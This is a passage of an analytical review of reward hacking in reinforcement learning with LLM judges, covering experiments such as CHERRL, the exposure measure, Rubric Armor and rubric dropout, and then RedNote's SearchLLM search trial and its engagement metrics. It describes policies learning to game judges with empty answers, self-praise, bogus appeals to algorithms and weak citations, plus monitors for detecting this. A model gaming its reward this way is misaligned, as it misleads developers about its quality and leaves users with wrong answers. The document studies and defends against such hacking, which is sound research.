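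Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on one set of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Worst response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
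| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The two Qwen models show that a larger judge was not necessarily safer. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help.

Retraining the judge worked better still. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on the mixture. On the questions in the table, it accepted none of the ten empty responses, and its agreement with people on normal answers remained high. This fix takes little effort, but developers have to know which kinds of response to include in the training data.

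At least one newer model still has this flaw. In tests from November 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released that year, accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 84.7% of mathematics problems.

### Exploitation of ordinary rubric judges

Reward hacking in rubric-based training is usually harder to notice than an empty response, because the policy writes a plausible answer and the judge gives it credit for criteria it has not quite met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured this without planting any flaws. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues asked three stronger models to check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

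| Training judge | Agreement with stronger judges before training, medicine and science | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% and 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The judge that did better on a fixed test also held up better in training, but the test understated how badly a judge could fail there. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 10% of the medical criteria on ordinary answers, whereas by the end of training most of the new credits it gave were wrong.

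The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, and these barely changed during training. In about a third of 53,447 cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer dealt with the right topic but did not make the required claim. In many others, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. Training could therefore exploit a judge by producing more of the flaws it already missed, without finding new kinds.

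### How soon hacking begins

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by adding a known bias to the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, computes:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A separate judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a certain feature and to 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used four features: specific words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself and a particular output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on a dataset of general instructions and on a dataset of health questions, for a total of eight settings.

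They dated the start of hacking to when two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. Hacking began in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It did not appear with blessing phrases on general instructions or with the output format on health questions, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there.

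To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers ÷ odds of the feature in other answers

A good answer here has a clean score above 0.5. If 20 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 other answers contain it, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is then about 0.38. A ratio below 1 means that self-praise tends to accompany worse answers, and a ratio above 1 means that it tends to accompany better ones.

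| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| General instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |

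Within each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. This is probably because training for quality also makes features that often appear in good answers more common, so the policy collects the bonus more often. When the feature accompanies bad answers, the clean score works against the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, though the pattern also held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

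Once it starts, hacking seems to spread faster when the policy can produce the feature more easily. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the output format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

The self-praise bonus made the model worse, but not every benchmark detected this. The model trained with the bonus on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without it and 42.8 for the original. On general instructions, the self-praising model also fell behind on a strict test of following instructions, with 23.7 against 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge picks the better answer, it scored 10.5 and the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard could have chosen the hacked model.

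### Which flaw training exploits first

In CHERRL, the judge paid the same bonus for every feature, yet hacking began at very different times. The judge's flaws alone therefore can't explain what happens. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two sides in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Lyu and colleagues predicted that training would first exploit the response pattern with the highest exposure, because GRPO can only reinforce a pattern that the policy produces and the judge accepts. Exposure is the expected number of responses with that pattern that the judge wrongly rewards per training step. It equals N × p × FPR, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

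In one run with 256 responses per step, two patterns appeared in responses that didn't solve the problem. Some said that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and others said that it followed from certain theorems.

| | Appeal to algorithms | Appeal to theorems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the policy's responses (p) | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Share that the judge accepts (FPR) | 61% | 90% |
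| Exposure | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

The policy began exploiting the appeal to algorithms at step 60. Exposure had predicted this exploit, with a start around step 82 and a likely range of 44 to 153. An audit of the judge alone would have flagged appeals to theorems instead.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges and 14 patterns, most of which other researchers had found to fool judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy uses that pattern. The false-positive rate alone predicted the first pattern correctly in 6 runs, and the policy's frequency of use alone did so in 2. In five runs, the first pattern ranked highest on neither factor.

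The study also gives the clearest evidence that a judge with higher accuracy on a fixed test can be easier to exploit. Two of the judges were a model and a version of it fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary responses (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

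These results come from an artificial setting, in which a policy with only 1.5 billion parameters solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues also seeded the patterns by adding them to the policy's fine-tuning data. Without seeding, only 19 of 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. In the main runs, seeded examples made up about a quarter of the data, far more than a developer would include by accident. The researchers therefore ran six more tests with two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. Exposure correctly identified the winning pattern in all six, including the run in the table.

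The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Early in training, the judge accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems, so a trick that it accepted earned well above the group's average reward and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, many legitimate answers also earned the reward, so the trick's advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

In three of the six extra runs, the pattern that took over first was later replaced by the other one, which the judge accepted more often. Exposure does not predict what happens after the first takeover, because once nearly every response in a group uses the same pattern, another can gain an advantage only if the judge accepts it at a higher rate.

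### Which flaws matter in search

None of these experiments trained a model to write answers from retrieved documents, so what they imply for search is an inference. The patterns to worry about are those that are both common in search answers and easy for a judge to accept:

| Pattern | How common it probably is in search answers | Why a judge might accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A citation of a page on the right topic that does not support the claim | Common, judging by audits of public tools | Judges often match the topic instead of the exact claim |
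| An answer to half of a two-part criterion | Common | This was the most frequent mistake by rubric judges |
| A precise figure without a source | Fairly common | Precision can look like evidence |
| A claim from an outdated page | Common for news and events | The page does support the claim |
| An empty opening phrase | Almost unknown | Some judges accept it, but a rule on length would catch it |

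Suppose that, on hard queries, 20% of answers contain a weak citation of the first kind and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of them. In a batch of 256 answers, the judge would wrongly accept about 256 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 15, on average. If one answer in 10,000 is an empty phrase and the judge accepts 70% of those, the average is about 0.02 per batch. The empty phrase looks worse in a test of the judge, but training would almost certainly exploit the weak citation first.

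Lyu and colleagues show that even with high exposure, a pattern gains, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. An answer with a weak citation would usually lose on an easy query, where most answers pass the grounding check, but it could win on a hard query, where few do. RedNote's training data include queries that had drawn complaints, and these are probably harder than average.

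The odds ratio is another reason to watch citations, detail and tidy structure. Good search answers tend to have all three, so training for quality will make them more common even before the policy learns that they can also hide a weak answer from the judge. Self-praise is less worrying because good answers seldom contain it.

### Finding flaws before training

An audit based on exposure needs few responses compared with training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each type of problem, about 5% of what a single training run generates. A search developer could sample answers from the starting policy, have experts or a stronger judge mark the bad answers that the training judge accepted, and sort them by type. The count of each type reflects both how often the policy writes such answers and how often the judge accepts them.

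Fixing only the most dangerous pattern may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the model exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The audit also covers only the failures someone thinks to look for, and its sample may miss rare patterns.

Developers can instead search for weaknesses in the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. One model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion while containing a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric might ask only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent.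 The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row bring no change.

On nine sets of paired answers, the better answer scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% under rubrics written in one step and 74.0% under the best competing method. The repaired rubrics' accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric.

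Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. They kept their lead when the tests controlled for length and style, which suggests that they had not simply learned to write longer answers. This evidence is indirect, though, because the tests did not track reward hacking during training. RubricArmor repairs the written criteria, not the judge, so a judge may still misapply a clear criterion. The attacking model may also focus on defects that the policy would rarely produce. DR Tulu avoids that problem by basing its evolving rubrics on what the policy actually writes, but this means it can address a bad habit only after the habit has appeared.

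### Limiting the damage during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make any one flaw harder to exploit reliably by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same query are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group stays fair. A version called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria all reward tidy organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear 12.5% of the time when dropped independently, but half the time when dropped as a block.

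Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them on separate questions every 20 steps. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B on science questions.

| Share of criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 | Fall from the best score by step 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
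| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. The gain was smaller on medical questions, where the late score was 30.1 at the higher dropout rate and 28.2 without dropout. The limited effect makes sense because dropout makes the incentive noisier but leaves its average about the same. A trick that satisfies most of the criteria still raises the reward at most steps.

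Developers who use a gate should probably apply dropout only to soft criteria. In the succulent example, if dropout removed the grounding criterion for a training step, answer B would pass the gate and earn 0.95 against answer A's 0.60. In that step, GRPO would push the policy towards the wrong diagnosis.

The remaining option is to detect when hacking starts and stop training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without seeing the clean scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting and narrows down when this began. In the six CHERRL runs with hacking, its best version was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average, and in one run it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately found nothing in three of the six runs. Each run contained a single planted bias, so a real run with several overlapping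 biases would be harder to monitor.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require another judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This difference in probability shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

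Periodically scoring answers with a stronger judge is more direct. In the dropout experiments, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token, which is too expensive for every training answer but affordable every 20 steps. This scoring may also help more than dropout. On the science questions, all three runs peaked near step 200. Stopping the ordinary run there would have kept a score of 67.5, about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. The training judge's score was still rising, so it gave no reason to stop.

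## What the RedNote trial showed

SearchLLM's training reward came mostly from LLM judges, so Wu and colleagues first checked how well those judges agreed with experts. They then compared several versions of the model on stored queries and tested one on RedNote's users.

### Agreement between judges and experts

The developers calibrated the judges on 40,000 samples from RedNote's search logs, which mixed ordinary traffic with past failures. Experts marked answers pass or fail on hard constraints and chose the better of two answers on preferences. Only one of the two expert groups described earlier saw the judge's reasoning. Senior annotators settled disagreements.

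A separate test used 800 to 3,600 examples per criterion, including many with known faults. It also covered two alternatives: a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a score, and a system that writes a new rubric for every query. The table shows how often each agreed with the experts on hard constraints.

| Hard constraint | Generative reward model | New rubric per query | RedNote's judges |
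| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No obvious hallucination in the first sentence | 49.3% | 69.1% | 92.9% |
| No hallucinated claims | 52.9% | 66.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct background knowledge | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| No gibberish or very poor text | 64.0% | 65.7% | 82.4% |
| No internal contradictions | 59.7% | 64.2% | 78.2% |
| No strong repetition or contradiction across turns | 80.6% | 83.4% | 94.2% |

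Calibration seems to have helped most with hallucinations, where the generative reward model did about as well as random guessing. The result is much less impressive for background knowledge, where the judge has to decide whether a sentence like "antibiotics do not kill fungi" is acceptable when no retrieved document contains it. Two different systems both scored exactly 84.19% on this task, which is what would happen if 84.19% of the examples had the same label and both systems gave that label every time. If so, RedNote's judge was barely better than one that labels every example the same way without checking it.

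LLM judges also score a seventh hard constraint, proper refusal when evidence is missing, but Wu and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on it, so it is unclear how well the judges can tell a justified refusal from a needless one like Answer C. The accuracy figures also combine wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones, though the two errors push training in different directions.

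The developers measured overall preference using AUC on 2,800 pairs of answers. AUC here is the percentage of pairs in which the system scores the answer that experts preferred higher, with a tie counting as half. RedNote's system scored 86.5, which means it disagreed with the experts on about one pair in seven. The query-specific rubrics scored 72.1 and the generative reward model 70.9.

The pairs came from earlier versions of the model and from human writers, so they could not include tricks that a policy learned from the final reward. Wu and colleagues also missed an easy test of the gate, which was to score the same pairs with a weighted sum and with the gate and see which agreed better with the experts.

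### The versions they trained

Every version began as Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. RedNote fine-tuned it on good answers from its own business to produce the baseline. Reinforcement learning then used the 500,000 queries described earlier, with 16 answers per query.

Each training step used a batch of 128. If that means 128 queries, the judges had to score 2,048 answers per step, 16 for each query. Scoring each answer on eighteen criteria would require nearly 37,000 verdicts per step, which would explain why judging took up 89% of the computing nodes.

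To test the gate, the developers trained one version with it and another with a weighted sum of the same judges' scores. They also tried three other methods:

- Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring answers.
- Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward.
- GRPO with the generative reward model in place of RedNote's judges.

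### The offline scores

RedNote's reward system then scored each version's answers. Each figure below is the average score across a group of criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Type | Supervised fine-tuning | Weighted sum | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Hard | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | Hard | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | Hard | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
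| Query | Soft | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Evidence | Soft | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | Soft | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | Soft | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gated version beat the weighted sum in six of the seven groups. Wu and colleagues also write that the weighted sum improved soft scores but hurt the hard ones, which the gate was meant to prevent. Their table does not support this. The weighted sum raised all three hard scores compared with supervised fine-tuning, and it scored 0.003 higher than the gated version on basic quality. That lead may well be noise, since the table gives no margins of error.

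The weighted sum also accounts for most of the improvement in hallucination. It raised the score by 0.054, about four-fifths of the total gain, and the gated version scored another 0.012 higher. That smaller gain could still matter to users, because it cut the remaining shortfall from 0.029 to 0.016.

These averages do not show how many answers contained a hallucination. If each of the group's four criteria is scored 0 or 1, an average of 0.984 means that between 1.6% and 6.6% of answers failed at least one, depending on how often the failures fell on the same answers. For the weighted sum, the range is 2.9% to 11.4%.

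The gate outperformed the weighted sum most on evidence, a group of soft criteria covering whether the chosen documents are relevant, useful and varied. The weighted sum gained almost nothing over supervised fine-tuning on this group, while the gate gained 0.128. The formula doesn't readily explain this difference, because the two rules give identical advantages when every answer in a GRPO group meets all the hard constraints, as long as they weight the soft criteria in the same proportions. If the two versions used different weights, that could explain part of the gap, and so could luck in a single training run.

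Even with the gate, the evidence group still had by far the lowest score. A separate system retrieves the documents, which limits how much the model can raise this score by making better choices.

The other methods were not far behind the weighted sum. Rejection sampling had the best score on basic quality, at 0.993, and beat the weighted sum on usability, at 0.895, but did much worse on hallucination, at 0.926. Direct preference optimization reached 0.951 on hallucination, but Wu and colleagues say that it tended to exploit easy patterns such as length. GRPO with the generative reward model was the only method with a hard score below that of supervised fine-tuning, and the only such score was format, which was 0.003 lower.

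A more serious problem is that the judges that produced these scores were also used to train the model. Wu and colleagues justify this by citing the judges' agreement with experts, but they measured that agreement on a fixed set of answers, and a policy can learn to produce the kinds of answers a judge scores incorrectly. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the least reliable because that version was never trained against the judges. The comparison between the weighted sum and the gate is fairer because both versions were trained against them, though one may have exploited them more than the other.

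### The training curves

Wu and colleagues may be right about the weighted sum if their claim is about how training progressed rather than how it ended. They report that training with the weighted sum was unstable and occasionally lost some performance on hard constraints in exchange for small gains in usefulness. They say the gated version first reached high scores on the hard constraints, and began to improve in richness and diversity only after those scores had settled above a threshold.

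The published gate has no such threshold. It rewards soft improvements from the first step, though by less when a constraint fails. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 on one of nine hard constraints, fully meets the other eight, and has a soft average of 0.70. Its reward is about 0.65. Fixing the failed constraint would raise the reward to 0.70, but so would raising the soft average to about 0.755. The order that Wu and colleagues saw could have other causes. For example, the hard scores started between 0.92 and 0.97, so they had little room to improve.

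They also describe a conflict between richness and conciseness, in which models that covered more information became wordy. They credit the gate with resolving such conflicts so that both qualities improve together. But richness and conciseness are both soft objectives, which the gate combines in the same kind of weighted average as before. The gated version did score higher on both richness and usability, the group that includes conciseness, but the gate doesn't obviously explain why.

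The scores in the curves also come from the training judges, so a policy learning to exploit those judges would produce similar curves that rise and then stay high.

### The blind comparison by experts

To check the automatic scores, Wu and colleagues had a large pool of experts compare SearchLLM's answers with those of representative baselines on 1,000 queries from the test set. The experts, who did not know which model had written which answer, considered factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic. They preferred SearchLLM's answers significantly more often.

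The expert comparison is the best evidence that the offline gains are real, because a trick that fools an LLM judge often won't fool an expert. It is weaker evidence about hard constraints. A win rate combines all the qualities the experts considered, so SearchLLM could win many comparisons by being better organised without making fewer false claims. An expert count of the answers from each version that fail a hard constraint would be more useful here.

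### The live test

In 2026, RedNote tested the gated model in its AI search against the supervised fine-tuning model already in production. RedNote randomly assigned users to groups based on their user IDs, and each group received 10% of live traffic over the same period. The developers tracked four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Result for SearchLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid consumption | Share of sessions in which the user spends more than 5 seconds on the answer | Up 1.03% |
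| Skipping | Share of sessions in which the user scrolls past within 1.5 seconds | Down |
| Repeated search | How often users reword their query immediately after seeing the result | Down 2.81% |
| Bad cases | Share of answers with a severe violation, such as a safety risk or an obvious hallucination | Stayed at a minimal level |

The percentages are relative changes, so the effects are smaller than they may look. If 60% of sessions counted as valid consumption before, the share would rise to about 60.6%, or six more sessions in every thousand. A repeated search rate of 20% would fall to about 19.4%. On a large platform, changes of this size still affect many people.

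Wu and colleagues report that all the gains were statistically significant at the 5% level, with a typical margin of 0.1 percentage points for valid consumption, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They do not say how long the test ran, which matters because users sometimes react to a change simply because it is new.

*AGR* (2026) describes a live test of another production search system, one that retrieves items instead of writing answers. Its developers gave both groups the same system for seven days to check that the groups behaved alike, then compared the old and new systems for another seven. Reworded queries fell by 0.69% (95% confidence interval: 0.20% to 1.13%). RedNote's reduction was about four times as large, though the products differ too much for a close comparison. The *AGR* team also measured relevance directly, as the share of searches whose top four results were strongly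 relevant.

The live test compared supervised fine-tuning with a model that had both reinforcement learning and a gate, so it cannot show that the gate was responsible for the results. Offline, training with the weighted sum achieved four-fifths of the improvement in hallucination and more than half of the improvement in usability, so it might have pleased users nearly as much. Testing it on a third group of users would have shown whether the gate made a difference. The published examples, including the one about the succulent, also compare SearchLLM only with supervised fine-tuning.

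### When a wrong answer ends the search

Wu and colleagues take fewer repeated searches as a sign that the first answer met the user's needs. But if the succulent's owner reads answer B for twenty seconds and leaves to buy antibiotics, the session also counts as valid consumption with no repeated search. Experiments with known right answers suggest that this happens often.

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Some used an ordinary page of search results, while others saw the same kind of page with an AI overview at the top. The researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer.

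| | Search results only | With a wrong AI overview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 |
| Queries per person | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Results opened per person | 2.00 | 1.88 |

Only the drop in correct answers was statistically significant. The slight rise in queries may be real, but a developer who tracked queries and confidence would have had little warning that many more people were leaving with a wrong belief. Participants with the overview were also less likely to open any search result (64.2% against 85.2%), and a search company could easily conclude that the overview had saved participants effort.

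This experiment compared people who saw an overview with people who didn't, so it doesn't directly compare right AI answers with wrong ones. An older study comes closer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. On the first four pairs, people with an AI search tool chose correctly about as often as people with a traditional search engine. On the fifth, the tool tended to give the better car's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made that car look worse. Only 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

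None of the tool's users checked a wrong figure by searching for it again. Thirty of the 51 made just one query on that task, and 23 of those 30 chose the wrong car. RedNote's measure of repeated search would have counted all 23 as satisfied. The tool's users also rated their experience much higher, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10, and its reliability about the same. The tool ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rate is out of date, but people's reactions to errors may have changed less. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people typically accepted wrong answers from a deceptive assistant, and their confidence stayed high.

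In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in which the model had low confidence. Participants then searched again more often, and their accuracy on the difficult task rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%. More repeated searching went with better decisions, but RedNote's measure is based on the opposite assumption. Li and Aral found that similar highlighting reduced trust, so a company that tracked only trust and repeated searches would probably remove a feature that helped its users.

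The offline scores and the experts' preferences both suggest that SearchLLM's answers improved, and better answers should reduce repeated searches. But wrong answers could also reduce them, so we can't tell from the reduction alone which was the cause.

### Daily audits and held-out domains

RedNote's developers have people audit a sample of answers every day for severe violations, so a confident recommendation of antibiotics could count as a bad case even if the user was happy with it. The audit is a good safeguard against a sudden collapse in quality, such as a policy that starts inventing sources.

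Audits are less able to detect small differences between models because severe errors are rare. If 1% of the baseline's answers contained one and 0.8% of the new model's did, auditors would need to check about 35,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the new model halved the rate, they would need nearly 5,000 from each. A bad case rate that stays minimal therefore suggests that the new model is not much worse than the old one, but is weak evidence that the gate made answers safer.

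Wu and colleagues also kept a few of RedNote's business areas out of the training data. The model performed well there too, which suggests that it had learned more than topic-specific habits. But this doesn't rule out reward hacking. If a judge accepts citations that match the topic but not the claim, a model that learned to write such citations for plant care could also write them in an area it had never seen. User behaviour in those areas is evidence independent of the judges, but it has the same weakness as the other engagement measures.

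### After the trial

No outside team appears to have published a replication, which would be difficult without RedNote's search logs and annotators. Researchers could more easily repeat the central comparison on public data. They could train the same model several times with a weighted sum and several times with the gate, then have people check both sets of answers for failed constraints.

RedNote has since merged its AI search feature, Wenyiwen, into its assistant, Diandian, according to *小红书做AI，打的是一场防守战* (奇点湃, 2026), a Chinese trade column from September. Each search now becomes part of a chat, so a user who is unhappy with an answer may ask a follow-up question instead of rewording the search. New figures for repeated searches may therefore not be comparable with those from the trial.

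According to the same column, Wenyiwen at first answered only 1% to 2% of queries. Its team wanted to reach 10%, but managers thought the impact would be too great and allowed 3% to 4%. The column does not mention SearchLLM, so it is unclear whether the merged product still uses it. If the trial had similar limits, its results apply only to the small share of searches that RedNote had chosen for AI answers, and the model might do worse on the rest.
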